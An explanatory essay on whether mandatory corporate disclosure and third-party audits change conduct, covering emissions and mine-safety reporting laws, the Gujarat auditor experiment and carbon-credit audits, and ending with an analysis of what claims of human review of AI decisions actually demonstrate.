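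The researchers took the emissions from the public register of the EU's carbon market, which already required independent verification of each site's figures, so British companies couldn't have produced the 8% by changing how they filled in their annual reports. The law also revealed very little, because anyone could already look up a steelworks in the register, although they had to find out who owned each site and add up the emissions themselves. After 2013, companies had to publish their totals in a document that their shareholders received, which the researchers compare to being put in a pillory.

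The sample has only 24 companies. If four had halved their emissions and the other 20 had changed nothing, the average would also have fallen by about 8%. An earlier version of the study by Downar and colleagues put the effect at 14–18%, and *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimated about 16% for the same law, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The register also covers only European sites, so a company that moved production to Asia would appear to have cut its emissions.

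The US Congress did something similar for mine safety in 2010, when it passed the Dodd-Frank Act. The act requires mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include safety violations and deaths in them. They must also file a separate notice when they receive certain orders from the mine safety agency, according to the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011). The agency was already publishing these records on its website.

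In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners don't. At the filers' mines, safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. Mine operators report injuries themselves, so underreporting could explain some of the fall in injuries, but not the fall in citations, which inspectors write.

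Repeating public information in SEC filings could make mines safer because investors read the filings and may never have visited the agency's website. When an "imminent danger" order appeared in a filing as well as on the website, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when it appeared on the website alone, and the typical fall in the share price was 1.4 percentage points larger. However, *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* found that the market didn't react to coal companies' mandatory disclosures of safety incidents. Investors may respond to an urgent notice but ignore a table in a quarterly report, or managers may have acted on a partly mistaken fear of how investors would react.

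In *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, law scholar Karen Woody objects that the law can't make mining safe while it excludes mines whose owners don't file with the SEC. The researchers used those mines as a comparison group, but the miners there didn't benefit from the law.

### Measuring without publishing

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has made large American industrial sites measure their greenhouse gas emissions since 2010. In the first year its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program covered more than 6,200 sites, which produced roughly half of the country's emissions. The EPA didn't publish the figures until January 2012, so for two years the sites measured their emissions but the public couldn't see the results.

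*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared American sites with Canadian ones, which had been reporting under a Canadian programme for years. After the American sites' emissions data were published, their emissions fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian sites'. There was no significant fall during the two years when emissions were measured but not published. This second result is weaker, because the American sites hadn't reported emissions before 2010 and Tomar had to estimate the earlier figures. It still counts against the common idea that companies improve whatever they measure.

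Competitors may have read the data most closely. The programme publishes figures for individual boilers and furnaces, so a cement maker that knows roughly how much cement a local rival sells can work out whether the rival burns less fuel per tonne. Sites that emitted more than their peers for the same output made larger cuts afterwards, and the spread of emissions within industries shrank by 20–31%.

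An unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more normal one, which could explain the larger cuts at the worst sites. Tomar tested for something like this by calculating each site's gap with its peers using both the figures that competitors could see at the time and newer figures that the EPA hadn't yet released. Only the gap based on the older figures predicted later cuts. If the worst sites were simply returning to normal, the newer figures should have predicted the cuts at least as well.

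The cuts were also larger where a site's senators favoured action on climate change, which suggests that companies were worried about future laws. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public. The greenhouse gas pages of one EPA database received just over 100,000 views between January 2013 and June 2020, or about 37 a day. That fits a readership of engineers and analysts better than a public outcry.

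Sites certify their own reports under this programme. The EPA runs electronic checks and can impose heavy daily fines, but it had never taken enforcement action when Tomar wrote. Some of the 7.9% could therefore come from sites counting their emissions favourably rather than cutting them. An older EPA programme, the Toxics Release Inventory, publishes factories' own figures for toxic chemicals and is famous for the large falls in reported pollution that followed it. But when the political scientists Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the Inventory with government air monitors in 2006, they found that the monitors did not always show the large falls that factories had reported. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the reported figures was also suspicious.

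### Mandates that set no numbers

China's 2008 mandate was much vaguer. It required companies in two stock exchange indexes to publish social responsibility reports, but didn't require them to spend anything on social responsibility. *The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities* (Chen, Hung and Wang, 2018) found that these companies became less profitable than companies outside the mandate. Pollution fell most in the cities where the mandate covered the largest share of companies. Between 2006 and 2011, industrial wastewater there fell by 28% and sulphur dioxide by 24%, according to HKUST's *CSR when companies pay and society benefits* (2019).

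These figures describe whole cities, so they can't show which factories polluted less. Cities with many large listed companies may also have faced more pressure from other policies. The results differed by ownership, which suggests that spending is a poor measure of a company's conduct. State-owned companies accounted for most of the lost profit, but private ones accounted for most of the fall in pollution. The researchers think that managers of state-owned companies spent more on social responsibility and used the money less effectively.

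The EU passed its first general mandate, the Non-Financial Reporting Directive, in 2014. It required large companies to report on environmental and social matters from the 2017 financial year. Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann (2022), in *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate*, found that companies began doing more about social responsibility before the directive took effect. Most of the increase came from companies that had previously done and reported little. They may have wanted something to write about in the first required report.

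Ernst's *Corporate environmental performance under the NFRD* compares European companies with American ones and estimates that the directive cut emissions by 14–22%. The cuts were concentrated in sectors that emit less. Total emissions fell by about 22% at financial companies and 25% at health care companies, but energy, materials and utility companies showed no statistically significant fall. The average financial company in the data emitted about 355,000 tonnes a year and the average energy company 13.6 million, so a 1% cut at the energy company would have saved more than the 22% cut at the financial one.

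Even the cuts that Ernst found are open to doubt. In finance and health care, they came mainly from suppliers' emissions, which are often rough estimates. Ernst also found that American companies with EU subsidiaries reduced their emissions compared with other American companies, and concluded that the directive had influenced them. That may be right, but the companies with EU subsidiaries were much larger, so big multinationals everywhere may have been cutting emissions in these years for other reasons.

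### Pollution that moved

The American programme applies only to sites that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year, so a company with several sites can improve its published figures by shifting emissions to smaller ones. Tomar left out power plants because they already had detailed reporting duties, but another team studied them. Plants above the threshold cut their emission rates by 7%, according to the NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), but rates rose by 25–56% at smaller plants that belonged to the same companies. In a later version of the study, Yang, Muller and Liang report that the reduction disappears across whole companies.

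This is good evidence that companies shifted emissions, but it doesn't show how many tonnes they shifted. If a plant just below the threshold increases its emissions by 56%, it adds about 14,000 tonnes, while a 7% cut at a plant that emits a million tonnes removes 70,000. A company would need five of the small plants to cancel out that cut, and some of them would then have crossed the threshold and had to report.

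Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Under Pressure?*, examined companies' worldwide emissions, including any that moved abroad. Companies covered by the American programme reduced their emissions relative to their size more than other companies did, but they did not reduce their total emissions more. Growth can explain such a difference. A steelmaker that emits 10% less per tonne of steel but makes 20% more steel emits 8% more in total. Bauckloh and colleagues criticise the studies by Downar and Tomar for tracking only regulated sites, and they cite earlier research that found no effect from reporting laws in individual American states. Their own data have a different weakness. The provider fills gaps by estimating emissions from a company's mix of business activities, and these estimates don't reflect changes in equipment, such as a new boiler.

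Tomar has a partial answer to the criticism. The cuts in that study were concentrated in industries such as cement, where production is hard to move abroad. But moving it to a small American site would have been easier, and Tomar's test doesn't rule that out.

Companies can also shift their effort from one subject to another. *The Externalities of Mandatory ESG Disclosure*, by Jiang, Kang and colleagues, found that when China required some companies to report what they did to reduce poverty, those companies spent more on reducing poverty but also polluted more. The increase in pollution was concentrated among companies that were short of money or faced fierce competition, which presumably had to take the money from other spending.

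A law that required companies to report on human oversight only for their largest AI systems would create the same opportunity. A bank could divide one lending system into six smaller ones, or improve its review of loans by moving reviewers from its fraud team.

### What the effective mandates shared

People who design these laws tend to recommend four features: a physical quantity, a fixed method for measuring it, easy comparison with similar companies, and an audience that can act on the result. The five mandates had these features to different degrees.

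| Mandate | Physical quantity | Fixed method | Easy comparison | Likely audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK emissions, 2013 | Tonnes | No, only "robust and accepted methods" | Partly | Investors, customers, staff |
| US mine safety, 2010 | Citations, deaths | Yes, from official records | Yes | Investors |
| US site emissions, 2010 | Tonnes | Yes, rules for each type of source | Yes | Competitors, legislators |
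| China, 2008 | Not required | No | No | Government, campaigners |
| EU directive, 2014 | Not required | No | No | Investors, campaigners |

The evidence is most convincing for the first three mandates, which all concerned something countable, partly because numbers help researchers as well as readers. Researchers could measure the effect of the British law because a separate register had been counting the same tonnes since before the law began. The Chinese and European results suggest that a mandate can have some effect without a physical quantity or a fixed method. But the European effect was missing in the most polluting industries, where vague reports are most convenient and real cuts are most expensive.

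The evidence that comparison with peers led companies to change comes mainly from Tomar. The finding that European laggards changed most is consistent with this explanation, but laggards also had the most room to improve.

The only feature all five mandates shared was an audience. That proves little, since almost any published report could have one. Better evidence comes from changes in who could see the same information. American factories didn't respond significantly while only the EPA saw their figures. Mines became safer, and British companies cut emissions, after already public information appeared in documents that investors were reading anyway. The audience doesn't have to be the general public, and for the American factories it may have been largely rival companies.

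For an AI company, this would be a reason to put its human reviewers' error rate in the documents that hospitals and banks compare before they buy, even if the figure is already on a compliance page. It would also mean that a confidential report to a regulator may change little unless the regulator acts on it.

### Checkbox reporting

A report can satisfy the law without giving readers anything to act on. Ernst notes that the 2014 directive set no binding standards or indicators, and that a company could leave something out if it explained why (the "comply or explain" principle). The easiest way to comply was to list what the company had in place, such as an environmental policy, a committee that meets four times a year, and a training course that 96% of staff have completed. Two chemical companies could publish identical lists even if one had spilled solvent into a river twice that year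 and the other never had.

The text around such lists is often boilerplate that would be equally true of any company. The cheap-talk index was designed to count this kind of writing.

Lists of policies have some value when companies start without any. A company that has to report on its environmental policy may have to write one first, and Fiechter and colleagues found real increases in activity among companies that had done little before. The lists become less informative once every company can report having every policy on them.

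The EU adopted the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) in 2022 to fix this. It abolished "comply or explain" and introduced common standards that specify what companies must report, including many figures. Two of its features still allow the old practices.

In a materiality assessment, a company decides which subjects are important enough to report. A subject qualifies if the company has a significant effect on people or the environment in that area, or if the subject could significantly affect the company's finances. A software company can therefore leave out subjects such as fish stocks, but a company with a pollution problem also gets to make the first judgement about whether its pollution is important enough to report.

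The CSRD requires limited assurance of sustainability reports and originally provided for a later move to reasonable assurance, the usual level for financial accounts. An auditor who gives reasonable assurance states that the accounts are right in all important respects. With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that nothing came to light to suggest the report is wrong. The auditor might ask how the company calculated its emissions and query a sudden drop, but not visit the factory to read the meter.

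### Cutting the mandates back

In February 2025, the Commission proposed scaling back the CSRD as part of an "omnibus", a bundle of amendments to several laws. In December 2025, Parliament and the member states agreed to limit the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. The original version would have covered many companies with 250 employees, and some smaller listed ones. The amendments also dropped the move to reasonable assurance and the planned compulsory standards for particular industries.

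The American programme has come under more direct attack. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting for most industries and to suspend it until 2034 for most of the oil and gas operations that would still be covered. It estimated that this would save companies up to $2.4 billion.

The argument for cutting back is that reporting is expensive, and much of the cost falls on companies whose reports hardly anyone reads. A company with 300 employees needs many of the same systems as one with 30,000. It may also receive questionnaires from larger customers that have to report on their suppliers. Similar complaints date back at least to the EPA's first proposal for its programme, which drew 766 letters about the rules for burning fuel, the largest source of emissions. Tomar found that most came from manufacturers who called the requirements excessive. Environmental groups sent seven and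 investors sent none.

The changes in conduct also had costs for some companies. Productivity at the mines covered by the Dodd-Frank Act fell by 0.9% compared with other mines, and the Chinese companies lost profit, but the British companies' margins didn't fall noticeably. A 13% fall in injuries is a large gain for the public, and the costs are a reason to cut a mandate only if they exceed the public's gains.

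The case against ending the American reporting programme is that it provides comparable figures for thousands of individual sites, which would be hard to replace. Without them, a factory manager can't see whether a rival burns less fuel, and a researcher can't see whether a company has moved its emissions to a smaller plant. Emissions may not go back up by 7.9%, because factories won't reinstall their old boilers, but companies would be under less pressure to make the next cut. Voluntary reports are a poor substitute because the companies with the worst figures have the most reason to stop publishing them.

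The two arguments are about different parts of the laws, and the European amendments removed some that should have stayed. Exempting smaller companies addresses the complaint about burden and loses only a modest amount of information, since large companies produce most of the emissions. Dropping compulsory industry standards is harder to defend. Ernst found no significant effect on total emissions in energy, materials and utilities under a directive that treated all industries alike, and concluded that heavy polluters might need requirements written specifically for them.

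## Auditors paid by the companies they check, and designs that made them truthful

A reporting law changes little if companies can get away with false figures. Many laws and standards therefore require an auditor, but usually let the company choose and pay it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors working on these terms invented pollution readings on a large scale. The same audit firms became much more truthful when someone other than the company assigned them, paid them and repeated some of their measurements.

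### Why the lenient auditor keeps the business

Suppose ten factories all break a pollution limit, and two auditors offer to check them for the same fee. The strict auditor reports every violation it finds and the lenient one reports none. When the factories choose an auditor the following year, the strict one will have to report fewer violations or find other work, even if no factory offers a bribe or mentions the result it wants.

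Competition on price makes this worse, because an auditor who has already decided what to report doesn't need to measure anything and can charge less. In Gujarat, a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees (then $800), but factories reported paying 24,000 on average. At that average fee, an auditor who did the job properly would have lost money. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a working paper by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), reported that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit businesses to concentrate on consulting. The researchers also found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but evidently not enough to keep auditors honest in general.

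Competition can lower standards even if every checker is honest. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modelled a market in which rating agencies understate risk to win business, borrowers buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors trust whatever they see. Suppose an honest agency mistakenly rates a bad bond as safe 20% of the time. If the borrower can ask three agencies, whose mistakes are independent, and publish only the best answer, the chance of a "safe" rating rises to

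*1 − 0.8³ = 49%*.

No agency has lowered its standards, but investors never see the ratings the borrower rejected. The economists' remedies included making borrowers pay before they learn the rating and publishing every rating an agency produces.

The 2012 working paper on Gujarat cites evidence from credit ratings. Standard & Poor's gave its top grade to collateralized debt obligations (bonds backed by pools of loans) in 2005–2007, and by mid-2009 it had downgraded 80% of them to below investment grade. Honest mistakes about the housing market could explain many of those downgrades. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

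Auditors may also favour a client without noticing. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, the former US environmental official Cynthia Giles describes experiments in which researchers told auditors to imagine working for one side of an invented deal. This biased their judgement even though no money was involved. In one experiment, auditors had to explain their reasoning to a small panel, which the researchers hoped would make them more careful, but the bias got worse.

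### Who approved the overstated carbon credits

Auditors had approved the inflated forest and cookstove credits described earlier. Giles and the law professor Cary Coglianese wanted to know whether a few bad auditors were responsible. Their paper, *Flawed third-party audits undermine the credibility of carbon offset markets* (2025), examined 95 projects registered with Verra that had substantially overstated their credits, according to Verra or peer-reviewed research. The projects protected forests, changed how farmers grew rice, or distributed cookstoves. Of the 33 auditors that Verra approved at the end of 2024, 21 (64%) had audited at least one of these projects. One auditor saw unattended fires across a forest site but still accepted that the forest had no risk of fire.

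The 64% shows that the failures weren't confined to one or two firms. It isn't the share of audits that go wrong, and Giles and Coglianese say their sample doesn't represent Verra's projects as a whole. Even an auditor who picked 30 of Verra's 2,485 registered projects at random would have a 69% chance of picking at least one of the 95. The argument that the payment system caused the failures depends more on research from elsewhere, including Gujarat.

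Verra replied that the party seeking certification pays the auditor in virtually every regulated industry, from financial accounts to food safety, and asked who else would. It argued that safeguards make auditors independent. Recognised accreditation bodies must approve all its auditors, and its own staff review every audit before it issues credits. Since 2024 it has scored auditors' performance, and it suspended four auditors over 37 rice projects. Verra added that four auditors had carried out most of the problematic validations (checks of a project's plan), and that the auditors were not responsible for the alleged fraud at C-Quest Capital.

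In replies republished in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, Giles and Coglianese answered that a conflict of interest doesn't disappear because other industries have it too. They pointed out that Verra hadn't denied the conflict. They had counted 305 audits of the 95 projects, and auditors had signed off on inflated credits whether the inflation came from fraud or a mistake. They also doubted that Verra would push auditors to be stricter, because its income depends on the number of credits.

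They consider carbon auditing especially vulnerable because it relies so heavily on judgement. Giles counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). If the credit calculation multiplies ten of those judgements together and the auditor lets each one be 10% too generous, the project receives 2.6 times the credits it should.

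The auditors' trade association gave a different defence. It said that auditors check whether a project follows the registry's rules, and that the integrity of the credits "remains the responsibility of the program operator". This is partly fair, because if the rules allow an inflated baseline, an honest auditor may have to approve it, whoever pays. But Verra has also said that auditors ensure a project's climate impacts are real, and a buyer who relied on that would expect more from an audit than the association says it covers.

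### Safeguards that had already failed in Gujarat

Verra's argument that safeguards can protect an auditor's independence is testable, because Gujarat had similar safeguards. The state's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 for factories with high pollution potential. Each factory chose and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the factory's air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

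Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) list the protections in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the published version of their study. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could check the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an inaccurate auditor and void its other reports.

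None of this made the audits believable. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, too little to pay for the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to get rid of the audits, complaining that the regulator did nothing with them.

The safeguards were weak. Auditors with degrees knew how to measure pollution but could still skip the measurements. A factory had to change its auditor after three years, but it could pick another lenient one. Auditors had little reason to fear losing their certificates because hardly anyone checked their readings.

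### The experiment

In 2009, the regulator and the researchers began a two-year trial covering all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of which made textiles. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new four-part system and left the other 240 under the old one.

The researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, whom it had to accept. They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. In what Duflo and colleagues call back-checks, staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. The colleges never competed for these audits, so they had no business to lose by contradicting an auditor.

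The fourth part, pay for accuracy, began in the second year. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

*(auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings*.

If an auditor reported 140 units of dust, the back-check found 190, and the standard deviation was 100, the result would be −0.5. Each auditor's average result determined their rank. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The formula had a loophole, since an auditor could offset a reading that was too low with another that was too high.

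Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare how inaccurate the auditors' reports were in each group.

### What the auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for dust from their boilers, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously similar, with most falling between 75% and 100% of the limit.

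| Share of dust readings just below the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Some factories under the old system were much cleaner than their auditors reported. Auditors apparently found it cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure, even when an accurate reading would have pleased the client.

Across all pollutants, 56% of the back-check readings at old-system factories met the legal limit. Auditors reported another 29% as compliant when they weren't. The new system cut this false compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Roughly three in ten factories in each group submitted no audit report, which could distort the comparison. The reduction was still 19 points after the researchers adjusted for differences between factories that did and didn't submit.

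Firms that were more honest to begin with might have volunteered for the new system, so the most useful comparison is within firms that worked in both systems. There were nine such firms in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit at a new-system factory than at an old-system one. A firm that reported truthfully at one factory and invented numbers at another didn't lack skill or training. A narrower test compared the levels these firms reported with the back-checks. Its result pointed the same way but was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

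### Less pollution, mostly at the worst factories

About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, reports this as a 28% cut in air and water pollution in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. But almost all of the improvement was in water, and the change in air pollution was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate also depends on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the highest readings. They had reason to believe those readings, since the factories had long records of violations.

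The number of factories that met the legal limits barely rose. One measure of organic waste averaged 191 milligrams per litre at factories whose wastewater got no further treatment, against a limit of 30. If it fell by 0.30 standard deviations, the average drop for water pollutants, it would still be about 130, which is much lower but more than four times the limit.

The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because they faced the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits changed factories' conduct where an accurate report led to a serious penalty. In a state whose regulator never closed factories, the same reform might have made reports accurate without reducing pollution.

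The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced a benefit of $7,300. They describe these figures as tentative, partly because they counted only what factories spent on buying pollution-control equipment, not the cost of running it.

### Which parts made the difference

The trial was too small to test each part separately, so the 80% figure is for all the parts combined. There is some weaker evidence about the individual parts.

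When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at new-system factories, with no such jump at old-system factories. Another change at the same time could explain this difference only if it affected just one of the two groups. Tentative evidence suggests that the back-checks also had an effect of their own. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at old-system factories, where they had previously had no reason to expect a check.

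Extra income alone doesn't explain the change, because firms that worked in both groups had the extra money but were more truthful in only one. Auditors earned about 21,000 rupees more per audit in the new system, but taking the measurements properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than not taking them. Unless somebody was checking, an auditor who cared only about this year's profit would have accepted the higher fee and kept inventing numbers.

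No evidence separates the effect of random assignment from that of payment out of a central fund. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the design depend on one another. Random assignment stops a factory from shopping for a lenient auditor, but not from bribing the one it gets. Back-checks make bribery riskier, but if factories could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. An auditor can't measure anything properly if the fee doesn't cover laboratory costs. A registry that copied only one part shouldn't expect an 80% improvement.

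### What became of the reform

The regulator approved the changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, which helped fund the study. The scheme included random assignment, a fee set in advance and rechecks by academic auditors, though 3ie's description doesn't include the bonus for accuracy. Since March 2015, software has assigned the auditors, so neither the regulator's staff nor the factories can influence the choice. Factories pay the fixed fee themselves, so one answer to Verra's question about who else would pay is that the audited company can, provided that it doesn't choose the auditor or negotiate the price.

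Verra also objects that the cost of a carbon audit depends on the project and has to be negotiated. Gujarat's factories differed too, but the researchers estimated a fair fee from the regulator's price list for taking samples. A registry could set prices by a project's type, size and remoteness. Some auditors would lose money on difficult projects, but random assignment should even that out over time.

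The Indian blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that nobody needed a long and expensive experiment to learn that independent auditors are more honest. The blogger argued that random audits were already common in some states for small works such as school buildings, and that the old system was so bad that any alternative would have looked good. The blogger conceded that the study gave officials the momentum to overcome resistance to a reform they had probably discussed many times. Verra still defends the arrangement that the experiment discredited, even though the result may have been predictable. The experiment also measured the size of the effect, which common sense couldn't have done.

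Only a new round of independent measurements could show whether the audits have stayed honest. The trial lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

India's environment ministry issued national Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025, creating a profession of registered environment auditors. India Briefing's *India’s Environment Audit Rules* (2026) was still offering businesses guidance on preparing for them in December 2026. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. Registration alone would do little to ensure honest audits, since Gujarat's auditors were already certified when they made up their readings.

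### What a back-check needs

A back-check works only if someone can measure the same fact twice. A boiler's dust emissions vary a little over ten days, but an auditor whose readings are consistently too low will stand out after a few visits. Nobody can do this for a carbon project's additionality, because a second auditor can't visit the forest that would have existed without the project. The second auditor can only make another guess, and if the two guesses differ, neither shows that the other is wrong.

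The inputs to a carbon audit are easier to recheck. Someone can count the households still using a stove, measure the forest cleared inside a project, or look for the fires that one auditor overlooked. These checks would catch false observations but not errors in the baseline, which is usually the larger problem in forest projects.

Random assignment is more widely useful, because it removes the auditor's reason to please the developer even where nobody can prove the auditor wrong. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) recommends assigning auditors randomly, publishing failed audits, and sanctioning auditors who repeatedly approve inflated credits. Publishing failures would stop developers from dropping a strict auditor and quietly hiring another, much as publishing every rating would in the model by Bolton and colleagues. Others have suggested drawing auditors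 from a global pool, but nobody had adopted this by July 2025, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Carbon market auditing process inherently flawed, concludes new paper* (2025).

*Climate and Health Co-Benefits in Low-Income Countries*, an older study of carbon-financed water filters in Kenya, suggested that developers hand their monitoring budgets to the organisations that certify credits. Those organisations would then hire independent evaluators to collect the data, so developers would no longer choose who checks their projects. But a certifier that earns a fee on every credit would also have a reason to prefer a generous evaluator, so it too would need to be paid a flat fee.

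When there is no existing fact to measure a second time, the checker can sometimes create one. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A bank could test the people who review its AI system's decisions this way, by slipping in a few it knows are wrong.

### Monitors that run all day

An auditor in Gujarat arranged visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its filters just for that day. A continuous emissions monitor prevents this by sending readings from inside the chimney to the regulator around the clock.

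Surat used such monitors to run a market in pollution permits. Of 344 factories that burned solid fuel and were already adopting the monitors, researchers chose half at random to trade permits. Those factories cut their emissions by 20–30% relative to the others, according to J-PAL. The other factories were adopting monitors too, so the result measures the effect of the market rather than of monitoring alone, but the market couldn't have worked without readings that people trusted. Delhi's plan for the winter of 2026 requires 2,354 industrial sites to install the same kind of monitors and connect them to the authorities, according to Das (2026), *Delhi targets 2,354 industries with tighter emission norms, APCD and OCEMS enforcement*.

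The device is vulnerable to tampering because it usually sits on the property of the company it monitors. Staff can feed clean air into the sampling tube or alter the calibration. In China, both companies and government officials have tampered with monitoring equipment. In 2017, a court in Xi'an jailed local environmental officials for stuffing cotton into the samplers at air-quality stations, whose readings the central government used to judge their city.

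Continuous monitoring therefore needs a pollutant that an instrument can measure on the spot, a device that is hard to tamper with, and somebody other than the factory to calibrate it. It also needs surprise back-checks, because a broken or doctored monitor can keep reporting acceptable levels. A log of human reviews has the same weakness if the company that runs the AI system also keeps the log.

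### Measuring from space

Satellites are useful for checking other instruments, even when they are less precise, because factories can't tamper with them. After China tightened its sulphur dioxide limits for coal power stations in 2014, the researchers Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond compared readings from the stations' own monitors with satellite data. In the regions with the strictest new limits, the monitors recorded large falls that the satellite data didn't confirm. The comparison can't prove that any particular station cheated, but inspectors can use it to decide where to go first.

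Satellites can only check things that are visible from above and large enough to stand out. Instruments that measure gases often cover many square kilometres at once, so they can check a big power station but not one dye works in an industrial estate. Clouds block their view, and organic waste in a factory's drain doesn't show up. Satellites are much better at showing where people have cleared forest, although they can't show what would have happened otherwise.

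### Inspecting the auditors

A public body can also inspect auditors while companies continue to hire them. The United States chose this for financial audits after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that decides which firms may audit listed companies, investigates them and can fine them. Under the act, it inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and check whether the evidence in the files supports the auditor's opinion. Three former heads of the SEC also wanted a rule making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt one.

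Some evidence suggests that inspection makes auditors tougher. Several foreign governments kept the board's inspectors out, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could study auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States and compare those the board could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. This suggests that they were more willing to annoy clients, but it doesn't show that their warnings were right.

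Inspectors need legal power to demand files, enough expertise to argue with the auditor, and secrecy about which files they will ask for. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect, and its staff improved the paperwork beforehand. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million over this and over cheating in internal training exams.

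An inspector rereads the auditor's file and, unlike a back-checker, doesn't usually measure the underlying fact again, so the inspector can miss a wrong answer in a neat file. But an inspector can criticise an auditor for accepting an implausible forest baseline without question, even though nobody can measure the true baseline.

Verra's staff already do something similar when they review audits before issuing credits. But the PCAOB gets its money from a levy on listed companies and brokers, which, unlike Verra's fees, doesn't shrink when its inspectors find fault with an audit.

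## What a claim of human oversight of AI says, and what reviewers achieve

A back-check needs something definite to measure a second time. The claim that "a human reviews every decision" is too vague for this, because it is true of any process in which an employee sees each decision, even if the employee sees only the AI system's score, has ten seconds for each file, and needs a manager's permission to disagree.

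### What "review" could include

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but can't exercise independent judgement. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or an incentive to disagree. To make an informative claim about its reviewers, a bank would have to cover at least the following.

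| Component | At a bank that uses AI to decide on loans | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | An employee opens every file | A log of names and times |
| Information | The employee sees the applicant's documents, not just a score | The reviewer's screen |
| Time | The employee has long enough to read them | Files per reviewer per day |
| Competence | The employee could judge the application unaided | Results on old cases with known outcomes |
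| Authority | The employee can change the decision without being penalised | The rules on overruling, and how managers treat those who do it |
| Effect | Final decisions are better than the AI system's own | A comparison of both with the right answers |

"A human reviews every decision" asserts only presence, though a customer will probably assume the rest.

Arithmetic can sometimes show that reviewers don't have enough time. An employee who confirms 400 decisions in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each, including the time to open the file.

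Reviewers with plenty of time and full authority can still make the results worse. Suppose a bank's AI system makes 10,000 loan decisions and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers correct 200 of these but also overturn 285 of the 9,500 correct decisions, so the bank ends up with 585 wrong decisions. If all mistakes are equally bad, reviewers help only when more than half of their changes are right, and here only 41% were.

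The bank could truthfully advertise that its reviewers corrected 200 errors, or that they overruled the system in nearly 5% of cases, and either claim would sound like active oversight. A low overrule rate would be just as ambiguous. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that if reviewers approve almost everything, the AI system may be very good or the review may be a formality.

### What the AI Act requires

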